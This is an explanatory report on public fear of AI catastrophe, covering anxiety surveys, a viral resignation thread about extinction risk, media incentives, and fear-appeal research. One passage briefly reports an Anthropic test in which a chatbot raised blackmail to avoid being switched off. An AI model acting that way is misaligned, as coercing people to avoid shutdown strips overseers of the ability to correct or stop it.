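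Hedrih's article appeared in March 2026, but its headline describes opinion in 2023, seven months after ChatGPT was released. The study also used "p(doom)", which normally means a probability, for statements about worry. An anxious person who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could have agreed with more of these statements than someone who put it at 20% but never thought about it.

The wording may also have created part of the link with neuroticism. Neurotic people tend to worry, so they are more likely to agree with a sentence that begins "I worry that", whatever comes next.

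The rest of the link could have several explanations. Lonely people may see more threats everywhere, including in AI. People frightened of AI may withdraw from friends who don't share the fear, and become lonely. Losing a job could make someone lonelier, less confident and more hostile to AI. Guingrich and Graziano questioned each person only once, so they couldn't tell which came first. Their random assignment doesn't help, because it determined who talked to a chatbot, not who was lonely.

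Fear of AI probably didn't make many people neurotic, because neuroticism is fairly stable in adults and few people had thought much about AI before ChatGPT. Loneliness and self-esteem change more easily, so fear of AI could have affected them. Researchers could test this by measuring fear, loneliness and self-esteem before and after a wave of warnings, to see whether lonely people became more afraid or frightened people became lonelier.

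### What an AI anxiety questionnaire measures

Psychologists usually study fear of AI with longer questionnaires. They ask people how much they agree with each of a set of statements, then use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements people tend to answer similarly. Each group becomes a "dimension" of AI anxiety.

Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, adapted 63 statements from earlier questionnaires. Between July and October 2024, 1,151 volunteers rated them from 1 to 5. Uğur and Dursun ended up with nine groups, using 806 people's answers to find them and the other 345 to check them.

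| Dimension | Statements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General AI anxiety | 16 | Unease about AI and its progress |
| Technology self-efficacy | 10 | Confidence in understanding and using AI tools |
| AI learning orientation | 8 | Curiosity about AI |
| Job-replacement anxiety | 6 | Losing work to AI |
| AI interaction anxiety | 6 | Discomfort in dealing with AI directly |
| Technoparanoia | 5 | Surveillance, control and misuse |
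| Technophobia | 5 | Avoiding or fearing new technology in general |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | The sense that society overlooks AI's risks |
| Cybernetic-revolt fear | 3 | AI acting on its own or dominating humans |

Only three of the 63 statements are about AI dominating people. Another 18 measure confidence and curiosity, which aren't forms of anxiety. A retired teacher who struggles with chatbots but expects no harm from them could get the same total score as a programmer who uses them expertly and dreads an AI takeover.

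Uğur and Dursun report that answers to the whole questionnaire were highly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of .931, where 1 is the maximum). But alpha tends to rise as a questionnaire gets longer, and a high value doesn't prove that the total measures a single thing, so the nine separate scores are more informative.

People who were more confident in their ability to use technology had less general AI anxiety, and Uğur and Dursun suggest building up that confidence as a remedy. But this study is also correlational, so calm people may be more willing to learn the tools. People who used AI were slightly *more* anxious about it than those who didn't, by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Age made no significant difference, unlike in the American polls. However, Uğur and Dursun work in Türkiye, and they recruited volunteers through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so their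 sample may not resemble the general population.

Under the extended parallel process model, predicting whether fear leads to action requires knowing whether people think a response to the threat would work. None of the questionnaire's nine dimensions covers whether people think anyone can influence what happens with AI. Technology self-efficacy is about using AI tools, and a programmer who dreads AI can still have plenty of it.

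### Distress after reading about extinction

Average distress can be low even when a small number of people are badly affected. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 on two Reddit forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, and used language models to help sort them by theme.

One user was "genuinely terrified" after learning what experts said about AI risk. The thought of systems vastly better than humans made them question their own existence and panic about dying young. An anonymized summary, possibly of the same post, describes a younger user who grew more anxious after encountering expert commentary on extinction. The user feared for their family, felt that life was losing its meaning, and saw AI as an uncontrollable force. This distress is much more severe than a poll answer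 of "very concerned" conveys. It is also close to hopelessness, since the user expected something terrible and thought nobody could control it.

Such posts show that this kind of distress exists, but not how common it is, because people who are calm about AI have little reason to post on these forums. Zhu and colleagues sorted 1,185 posts by theme. Of these, 146 (12%) were mainly about existential risk and related worries, and some of those discussed technical questions. Another 39% concerned compulsive chatbot use and its effects, which is unsurprising because one of the two forums is for people who feel addicted to chatbots.

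Zhu and colleagues go further and write that for some users, exposure to speculation about AI risk is "sufficient to trigger panic, hopelessness, and identity-level distress". Their data can't support that claim, and the paper they cite for it is about adolescents' dependence on AI. They acknowledge elsewhere that their study doesn't establish causes and that distress about AI often occurs alongside other mental health problems. A user who is terrified may have been well before reading about extinction, or may already have been anxious and looking for a reason.

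Other posts show that fear and helplessness can occur separately. One user, who saw AI development as a gamble that could end in catastrophe or utopia, called for regulation and public resistance. Another felt helpless after repeatedly failing to get past an automated customer service system to a human being. Little was at stake, but the user's efforts had made no difference, as in the classic experiments on helplessness.

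### Feeling unable to do anything

Poll respondents occasionally express the same feeling. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC survey reported by the Los Angeles Times, expects self-driving trucks to take over his route. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. The published results don't show how many respondents would agree with him.

*Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) describes "fatalism" about AI in a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34. The word suggests that many young people have stopped believing they can affect the outcome. The accompanying chart instead shows that 3% had lost a job because of AI, 24% knew someone affected, and 61% knew nobody whom AI had replaced. These figures don't measure fatalism, but they make it less likely that most young people's pessimism comes from losing work themselves.

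Answers to policy questions indirectly suggest that many people don't see action on AI as futile. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. Given four options for the pace of AI, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. However, as in the experiments with job forecasts, people may support rules that they don't expect to pass.

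No representative survey is known to measure hopelessness about AI directly or track it over time. The survey of young mathematicians included questions about motivation, but its respondents were volunteers from one profession. Several representative surveys track related attitudes. Pew has compared concern with excitement since 2021, and Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation now have two years of answers about hope. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from about 1,300 US adults in February and March 2026 and from a similar number in June and July.

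A survey like Annenberg's could measure hopelessness with a few more questions. Pollsters would have to ask each respondent whether they expect AI to turn out badly, whether they could do anything alone to change that, and whether governments or large groups could. They would also need to ask about hopelessness in general, because someone who is hopeless about everything will be hopeless about AI too. If pollsters had asked the same people these questions in August and October 2026, they could have seen whether September's warnings left people more hopeless or only more concerned.

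## How do warnings of AI catastrophe spread?

For years, people who expected AI to cause a catastrophe mostly discussed it with one another. They reached a wider public through a statement by scientists and executives, a popular book and paid videos. Then, in September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X, and its first post drew 169 million views in five days. More senior people had already said most of what Coxon wrote. The thread probably spread so far because his colleagues publicly agreed with him and because many Americans were already angry about AI, but one episode isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

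### From forums to paid videos

For years, users of specialist websites such as LessWrong discussed the idea that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might escape human control and kill everyone. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings brought the idea to more readers, as Ball recounts in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement asking that the risk of extinction from AI be taken as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. The signatories included the heads of the leading American labs, so journalists could attribute the claim to the people building the technology. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile account of the movement behind these warnings, says it went from the fringe to the mainstream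 in 2023.

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. The title states its warning in six words, without a probability or a date. Ball writes that the book summarizes a "terrified (and some say terrifying)" view of superintelligence. Hank Green, who presents science videos on YouTube, interviewed one of the authors and said he took such views seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted him in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 report on campaigns to reach the public through online creators.

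After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an OpenAI executive blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, but that is weak evidence that the book was connected to the attack. OpenAI also has an interest in discrediting people who want to stop its work.

Campaigners turned to creators because few people were watching the campaigners' own videos. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views on its whole YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid to make with another creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of Green's programme *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, has funded 30 projects since 2025 and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley took on experienced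 creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made was about AI's effects on society. Work about job losses could count towards this, as well as work about extinction.

ControlAI's numbers mostly measure the size of the audiences it paid to reach. *SciShow* had regular viewers before ControlAI sponsored it, and we can't tell from a view whether anyone believed the warning or passed it on. The Coxon thread is more informative about how warnings spread, because other people chose to share it.

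### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On the evening of 8 September he announced in seven posts that he had quit. In the first, he accused both companies of racing to build "self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives".

International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon as writing that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt locked in a race because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He suggested that the solution might include a temporary ban on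 making models more capable.

The sentence about killing everyone is a claim about what AI developers believe. Coxon's colleagues could confirm it from their own experience, and some soon did. Less than an hour and a half after that post, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI do what people intend, replied, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at over 10% in the next ten years. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control.

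Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad might be only a few years away, and that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones, TechCentral.ie reports. According to Common Dreams, Marks said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible companies would otherwise build the technology.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the posts with their view counts. Hubinger's reply, which added a percentage, had 40.2 million views, while the post he was answering had 24.1 million.

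### How the story changed as it spread

Some of the qualifications were easy to miss. Hubinger said that current models were not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN that there was "no risk of extinction" right now. But according to TechCentral.ie, many readers saw some variant of the sentence "Artificial intelligence could kill off humanity within the decade". That sentence leaves out who believes this and the roughly 90% chance that Hubinger left for other outcomes.

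The deadline also seemed to get closer. In his thread, Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, but he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027, and he told WIRED that his former colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time". Losing control of AI in 2027 and dying in 2030 are different events, but someone skimming headlines could easily take them for a single event whose date had moved up.

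Coxon's status also grew. Several outlets called him a whistleblower, which suggests he had exposed wrongdoing. But the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He was worried about where the industry was heading.

### From X to television and Washington

PBS News Hour opened with the story the next day, when the first post had passed 70 million views. Coxon appeared on CNN that evening. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Ball reports that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Coxon later appeared on NBC's *Meet the Press* and gave a BBC interview in which he said that some colleagues had looked at rural property (SmarterArticles).

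*Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was considering slowing down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay. Sharma notes that Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down when others proposed it in 2023.

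The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, points out that Amodei and Coxon agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. The public heard a chief executive endorse a warning about his own company, which then continued developing AI.

In Congress, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, but he had announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. The thread can at most have drawn attention to it. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

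President Trump dismissed the warnings. When asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump had already called climate change and the Russia investigation hoaxes. His adviser David Sacks and the co-hosts of Sacks's podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop". These denials probably helped to spread the warning, since news reports about them repeated it to people who had not seen the thread.

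### Why this thread and not the earlier ones

The episode may have spread so widely because Coxon was an insider, because he gave a short deadline, because Hubinger stated a probability, or because colleagues agreed. Comparing it with earlier resignations helps to narrow down which of these mattered. The view counts come from paddo and from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

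| Resignation | What the researcher warned of | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | About 6 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The labs were "gambling with our lives" | 169 million by 13 September |

All three were insiders, so insider status alone can't explain the difference. Stating a probability can't explain it either. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hinton had put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%, and Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Axios suggests that people outside the labs hear such numbers differently. A researcher may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but few people would board a plane with a one in ten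 chance of crashing.

A deadline within the decade probably made the threat feel more personal, because most readers expect to be alive in 2030. In the extended parallel process model, this is called higher perceived susceptibility. But nobody tested whether the thread affected readers differently without the date.

According to paddo, agreement from colleagues was decisive because it made one man's claim look like a disclosure. The blog uses the term "preference cascade", from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, for what happens when people who privately hold a view start to voice it once they see others do so. The replies support this to some extent. Anna Wang, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's fears were "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

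However, many of these people had already gone public. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI development might outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support tools for slowing it down. It didn't mention anyone dying. The signatories may have meant much the same thing as Hubinger, but his sentence was clear without further explanation.

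It is also unclear how much of the thread's success came before the colleagues spoke. According to paddo, sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. The timing looks like an ordinary press embargo, but it gave the thread early publicity. Hour-by-hour view counts would show whether the steep rise began before or after Hubinger's reply.

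Lichtenberg emphasises the audience more. Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, as Sharma was resigning. By September, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing. There was no such backlash when Hinton left Google in 2023. People who already resented AI companies over electricity bills had a reason to share a post accusing those companies of recklessness.

Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, so they repeat it, and others encounter it more often. True and false claims can both spread this way, and the trigger may be as arbitrary as which account shares a post first. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

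The numbers fit a cascade fairly well. Wang's short reply got 2 million views, about twice as many as Sharma's resignation announcement, which is hard to explain by the reply's wording. People reposted Sharma's announcement about five times per thousand views, compared with about once per thousand for Coxon's. This comparison is unfair to Coxon because Sharma's smaller audience probably contained more people who already cared about AI safety. Still, the rates are not evidence that the typical person who saw Coxon's post was unusually eager to share it.

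Views are also a poor measure of belief. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and many of those people may have scrolled past or thought it was nonsense. Lichtenberg nevertheless treats more than 100 million views as if that many accounts had told politicians that extinction was now a respectable topic. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* suggests that most people responded by asking why there was so much concern about AI, since nuclear weapons and climate change were already greater threats.

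### Negative words and clicks

The best evidence that negative wording attracts readers comes from news headlines. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed 22,743 experiments in which the website Upworthy showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. Together, the headlines appeared more than 370 million times and drew about 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

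This effect is small. The average headline got about 15.4 clicks per thousand appearances, and one more negative word would raise that to about 15.8. Robertson and colleagues also found that sad words raised the click rate while fearful words slightly lowered it. The study is therefore better evidence that negative headlines attract clicks than that frightening ones do. Upworthy's headlines also date from 2013 to 2015, and the study measured clicks rather than shares.

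Creators who make videos about AI tell more dramatic stories. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the possibility of using blackmail to avoid being switched off. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and he says the video then got 10 million views (The Philadelphia Inquirer).

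YouTube recommends videos partly according to how people respond to them, so a few extra clicks per thousand early on can grow into a larger advantage, though they couldn't turn a flop into a hit on their own. Something else may also have changed at the same time as the title. And because creators tend to recount their successes, we can't conclude from Spartz's story that alarming videos about AI generally do better than calm ones. Finding out would require sampling AI videos at random and comparing their views, adjusted for the size of each channel.

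### Do AI companies gain from frightening people?

Many critics think the warnings are good for AI companies' business. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, coined "doom trolling" to describe how companies solemnly describe the harm their models will do while acting as if they can't prevent it (Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’*). A cybercrime investigator whom Moneywise interviewed adds that if AI threatens civilization, only a few large companies will seem trustworthy enough to build it, which keeps out smaller rivals.

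Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and a leaked draft of its prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity". The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) offers three possible reasons for the warning. Anthropic may have thought it prudent to mention a danger that its chief executive had already discussed. It may have been "doom-bragging" about how powerful its product was. Or it may have wanted to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion the year before. The first reason doesn't imply an ulterior motive, since companies list anything that might go wrong in a prospectus.

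The people who gave the warnings say they believe them. Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, told Axios that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asks whether they will still feel that way once the share sale brings in billions.

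Hubinger's reply would have been odd marketing, because he told potential customers and investors that Anthropic had no plan for controlling the technology it was trying to build. Sacks responded by demanding an investigation of Coxon's claims before the share sale went ahead. According to Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, MIT Technology Review made a similar argument that companies like to call their products world-changing, but calling them potentially catastrophic is not an obvious way to sell them. About half of Americans in the POLITICO poll thought that the AI leaders issuing warnings really believed them (SmarterArticles).

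Sincerity doesn't settle the matter, because a company can profit from a fear that its employees really feel. It also doesn't answer the part of Newport's complaint about acting helpless. When Marks explained that developers carry on because they believe they are in a race, he combined a doom narrative with an inevitability narrative. Even if he was completely honest, a reader who accepts both narratives holds the two beliefs that make up hopelessness.

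### Distraction and false expertise

Other critics object that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. The Los Angeles Times column mentions job losses and environmental damage from data centres. Alex Hanna complains on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that famous AI scientists who start warning about extinction get more attention than people who evaluate actual harms.

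This could be true of a news programme, which has limited time, but it is less clearly true of the public. Anger about electricity bills and data centres came before the Coxon thread and, if Lichtenberg is right, helped it spread. Critics would have a stronger case if people had become less concerned about jobs or data centres after hearing about extinction.

Some critics say the warnings are wrong, or that nobody could know whether they are right. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who studies the security risks of new technologies, calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone.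 Even paddo, who finds Hubinger's statement remarkable, calls Hubinger's 10% figure a belief and not a measurement.

Ball questions who counts as an expert. He argues that the industry has spent years cultivating the myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that journalists therefore assumed the people making AI must know best. Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months, and his job was to make models more capable. That was long enough to learn what his colleagues feared, but their agreement with one another is much weaker evidence about whether those fears are justified.

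## Do warnings of catastrophe make people give up?

Reading that AI could cause a catastrophe makes people more inclined to think so, and they stay about as concerned as before about the harm AI does now. Nobody knows yet whether such warnings also make people hopeless, because the researchers who tested them reported mainly on beliefs. Researchers have studied frightening messages about disease and climate change much more, and have found little sign that they make people give up. But this older evidence may make warnings about AI look safer than they are, because people frightened by AI can't do anything as simple as getting vaccinated after reading a leaflet about tetanus.

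### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three preregistered experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Three groups each read five news headlines and the opening lines of the articles. One group's headlines were about AI as a catastrophic risk, another's were about the harm it already does, and the third's were about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Participants then answered questions such as what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much each would matter.

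People who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, they thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result just missed significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing dozens of predictions, some of which would look right by chance. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In the first, the catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harm.

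So worrying about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about other AI risks. Institutions may be different, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. For example, a legislature that spends its only AI hearing of the month on extinction has no time left for deepfakes, even if every member worries about both.

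Participants thought catastrophe was less likely than present harms but, oddly, rated the two as having about the same impact if they happened. Taken literally, their ratings mean that a catastrophe for humanity would have about as much impact as biased software and misinformation. They may have given everything a high score, or they may not have pictured the catastrophe.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether warnings make people give up. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure hopelessness. Their 19 outcomes included signing a petition and feelings towards AI, but the article's main text gives results only for beliefs about risks and benefits. The researchers questioned each person only once, so they couldn't see whether anyone's mood changed over the following days.

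### An evening at Harvard

Five headlines are a mild warning. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a book talk at Harvard to hear Nate Soares argue that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

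| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| "Very" or "completely" confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The change was smaller than the median suggests. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the mean rose by about six points and 61% of people did not change their answer. The biggest change was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom gave a higher probability afterwards and none a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none went up and two went down.

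The people in this audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about extinction. Even before the talk, their median answer was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. But the Harvard question, unlike the researchers', told people to assume little interference with AI companies. Someone who answered 70% could therefore still be quite hopeful, because they might think that a treaty would reduce the risk to almost nothing.

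Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and there was no comparison audience. People who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. Some may have skipped the second for unrelated reasons, but anyone the talk drove to despair could also be among those 40.

Kestin and Soares did not ask about mood, hopelessness or what people intended to do, and they did not follow up with anyone. One more survey a month later, asking how people felt and whether they had done anything about AI, would have shown more about giving up than both surveys that evening.

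### Frightening people about their health

Health campaigns have deliberately frightened people for decades, and researchers have run hundreds of experiments on the effects. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of those who got the frightening message scored above the average of those who didn't.

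Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested two versions of the idea that frightening messages need to include assurance that the recommended action works or that people can carry it out. According to the strong version, a message without either assurance backfires, while according to the weak version it is only less effective. The data supported only the weak version, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

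Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, disagree and conclude that the existing evidence does not show that fear appeals work. In line with the extended parallel process model, they expect people to react defensively to a threat when they see no effective way to cope with it. They argue that a proper test must measure behaviour and compare a threatening message with a non-threatening one, both among people who see an effective way to cope and among people who do not. White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, reply that laboratory experiments do show changes in behaviour.

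Researchers on each side have published a meta-analysis. Dolores Albarracín also co-wrote *Appealing to Fear*, while three of the critics had published a meta-analysis in 2013 that estimated the average effect on behaviour at only 0.11 standard deviations. That estimate came from eight comparisons and was too imprecise to rule out zero.

The critics have good evidence that researchers seldom measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more or less likely to get the vaccine than people who saw one that wasn't frightening.

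*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a newer meta-analysis, examined the two kinds of reassurance separately, pooling 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals worked better when they included evidence that the recommended action was effective, such as a statement that vaccination is the best protection against tetanus. Telling people they could carry out the action made no detectable difference.

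That second result doesn't show that self-efficacy is unimportant, because people may not believe the reassurance. Bigsby and Albarracín summarize an earlier meta-analysis, by Sheeran and colleagues, of attempts to make people more aware of a risk. Attempts that also raised people's belief in the remedy did better by 0.38 standard deviations, and those that raised people's belief in both the remedy and themselves did better by 0.98. There were only seven or eight studies of each kind, but the contrast fits Teasdale's finding that only a real success restored people's performance.

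Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at messages that cast doubt on the remedy, for instance by describing breast self-examination as a poor way to detect cancer. These doubts had no clear effect on how well the fear appeal worked. This seems encouraging for people who warn about AI, since it suggests that a frightened audience won't necessarily give up when told that a remedy may not work.

But a woman who reads that self-examination is unreliable probably knows that doctors have other ways of finding breast cancer. As Bigsby and Albarracín note, people who get no information about a remedy fall back on past experience and what they already believe. A smoker who sees a poster about lung cancer can think of quitting even if the poster doesn't mention it. Health experiments therefore rarely test anyone in a position like that of a person who believes that AI will kill everybody and has never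 heard of anything that might prevent it. The absence of backfires in health research is only weak evidence about how that person would react to a warning.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is closer to AI because no individual can stop it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A comparison group read a passage of literature.

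Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished.

Willingness to share was a poor guide to the gloomy message's other effects. The message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest gain of the 11, but people who read it planted fewer trees than the comparison group. It also reduced support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change.

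Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a tree seem futile against such an enormous problem, in line with learned helplessness. They also suggest that time could explain the result, because the four approaches that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete, and people who expect a 15-minute survey may stop when the time is up. Some approaches still reduced planting after the researchers adjusted for time, so time may not explain everything.

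Nobody measured helplessness itself, but it is a less convincing explanation for the drop in planting because other approaches also reduced planting. One appealed to people to work together, and another asked them to write a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what they were doing now about climate change. The letter raised support for climate policy more than any other approach in the tournament, which would be surprising if it had convinced people that action was useless.

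People who were willing to share the climate fact also tended to plant more trees, whichever message they had read, so sharing doesn't seem to have been an excuse for doing nothing else. Sharing is easier than planting trees, and a frightening message can increase easy actions without increasing hard ones. The Coxon thread, which millions of people saw and thousands reposted, could similarly have led people to repost it without leading them to do anything harder.

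### Young people who say humanity is doomed

An experiment lasting a few minutes can't show how growing up with warnings affects people. The best-known evidence on this comes from a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, carried out in May and June 2021. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) reports that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 75% said it made them think the future was frightening. More than 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives.

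Hickman and colleagues also asked about powerlessness, something most pollsters don't do when they ask about AI. The table gives the overall results and those for four of the countries.

| | "Humanity is doomed" | Feel powerless | Feel helpless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten countries | 56% | 56% | 51% |
| India | 74% | 59% | 63% |
| Portugal | 62% | 58% | 33% |
| France | 48% | 68% | 51% |
| United States | 46% | 48% | 46% |

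Expecting doom while feeling powerless is close to hopelessness, but countries where more people expect doom don't necessarily have more people who feel powerless. Young people in France were much less likely than those in India to say that humanity was doomed, yet more likely to feel powerless. Hickman and colleagues report each answer separately, so we can't tell how many people both expected doom and felt powerless.

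It is easy to read too much into single words in the survey. In Portugal, nearly twice as many people chose "powerless" as "helpless", although the words mean almost the same thing in English. Translation may explain the difference. Participants could also answer only yes, no or "prefer not to say", so a brief, mild feeling counted the same as despair. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey but had no part in the analysis.

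People's worry about climate change correlated only weakly (0.22) with how much they said it interfered with their daily lives. Differences in worry accounted for about 5% of the differences in reported interference. If fear of AI works the same way, pollsters who ask only about concern will learn very little about who is suffering.

Hickman and colleagues did not measure mental health or ask what participants had done about climate change, so those who agreed that "humanity is doomed" may have been expressing anger as much as making a forecast. Their generation organized school strikes for the climate. Participants were also more likely to feel betrayed by governments than reassured. Among equally worried participants, those who felt more betrayed had more negative thoughts about the future.

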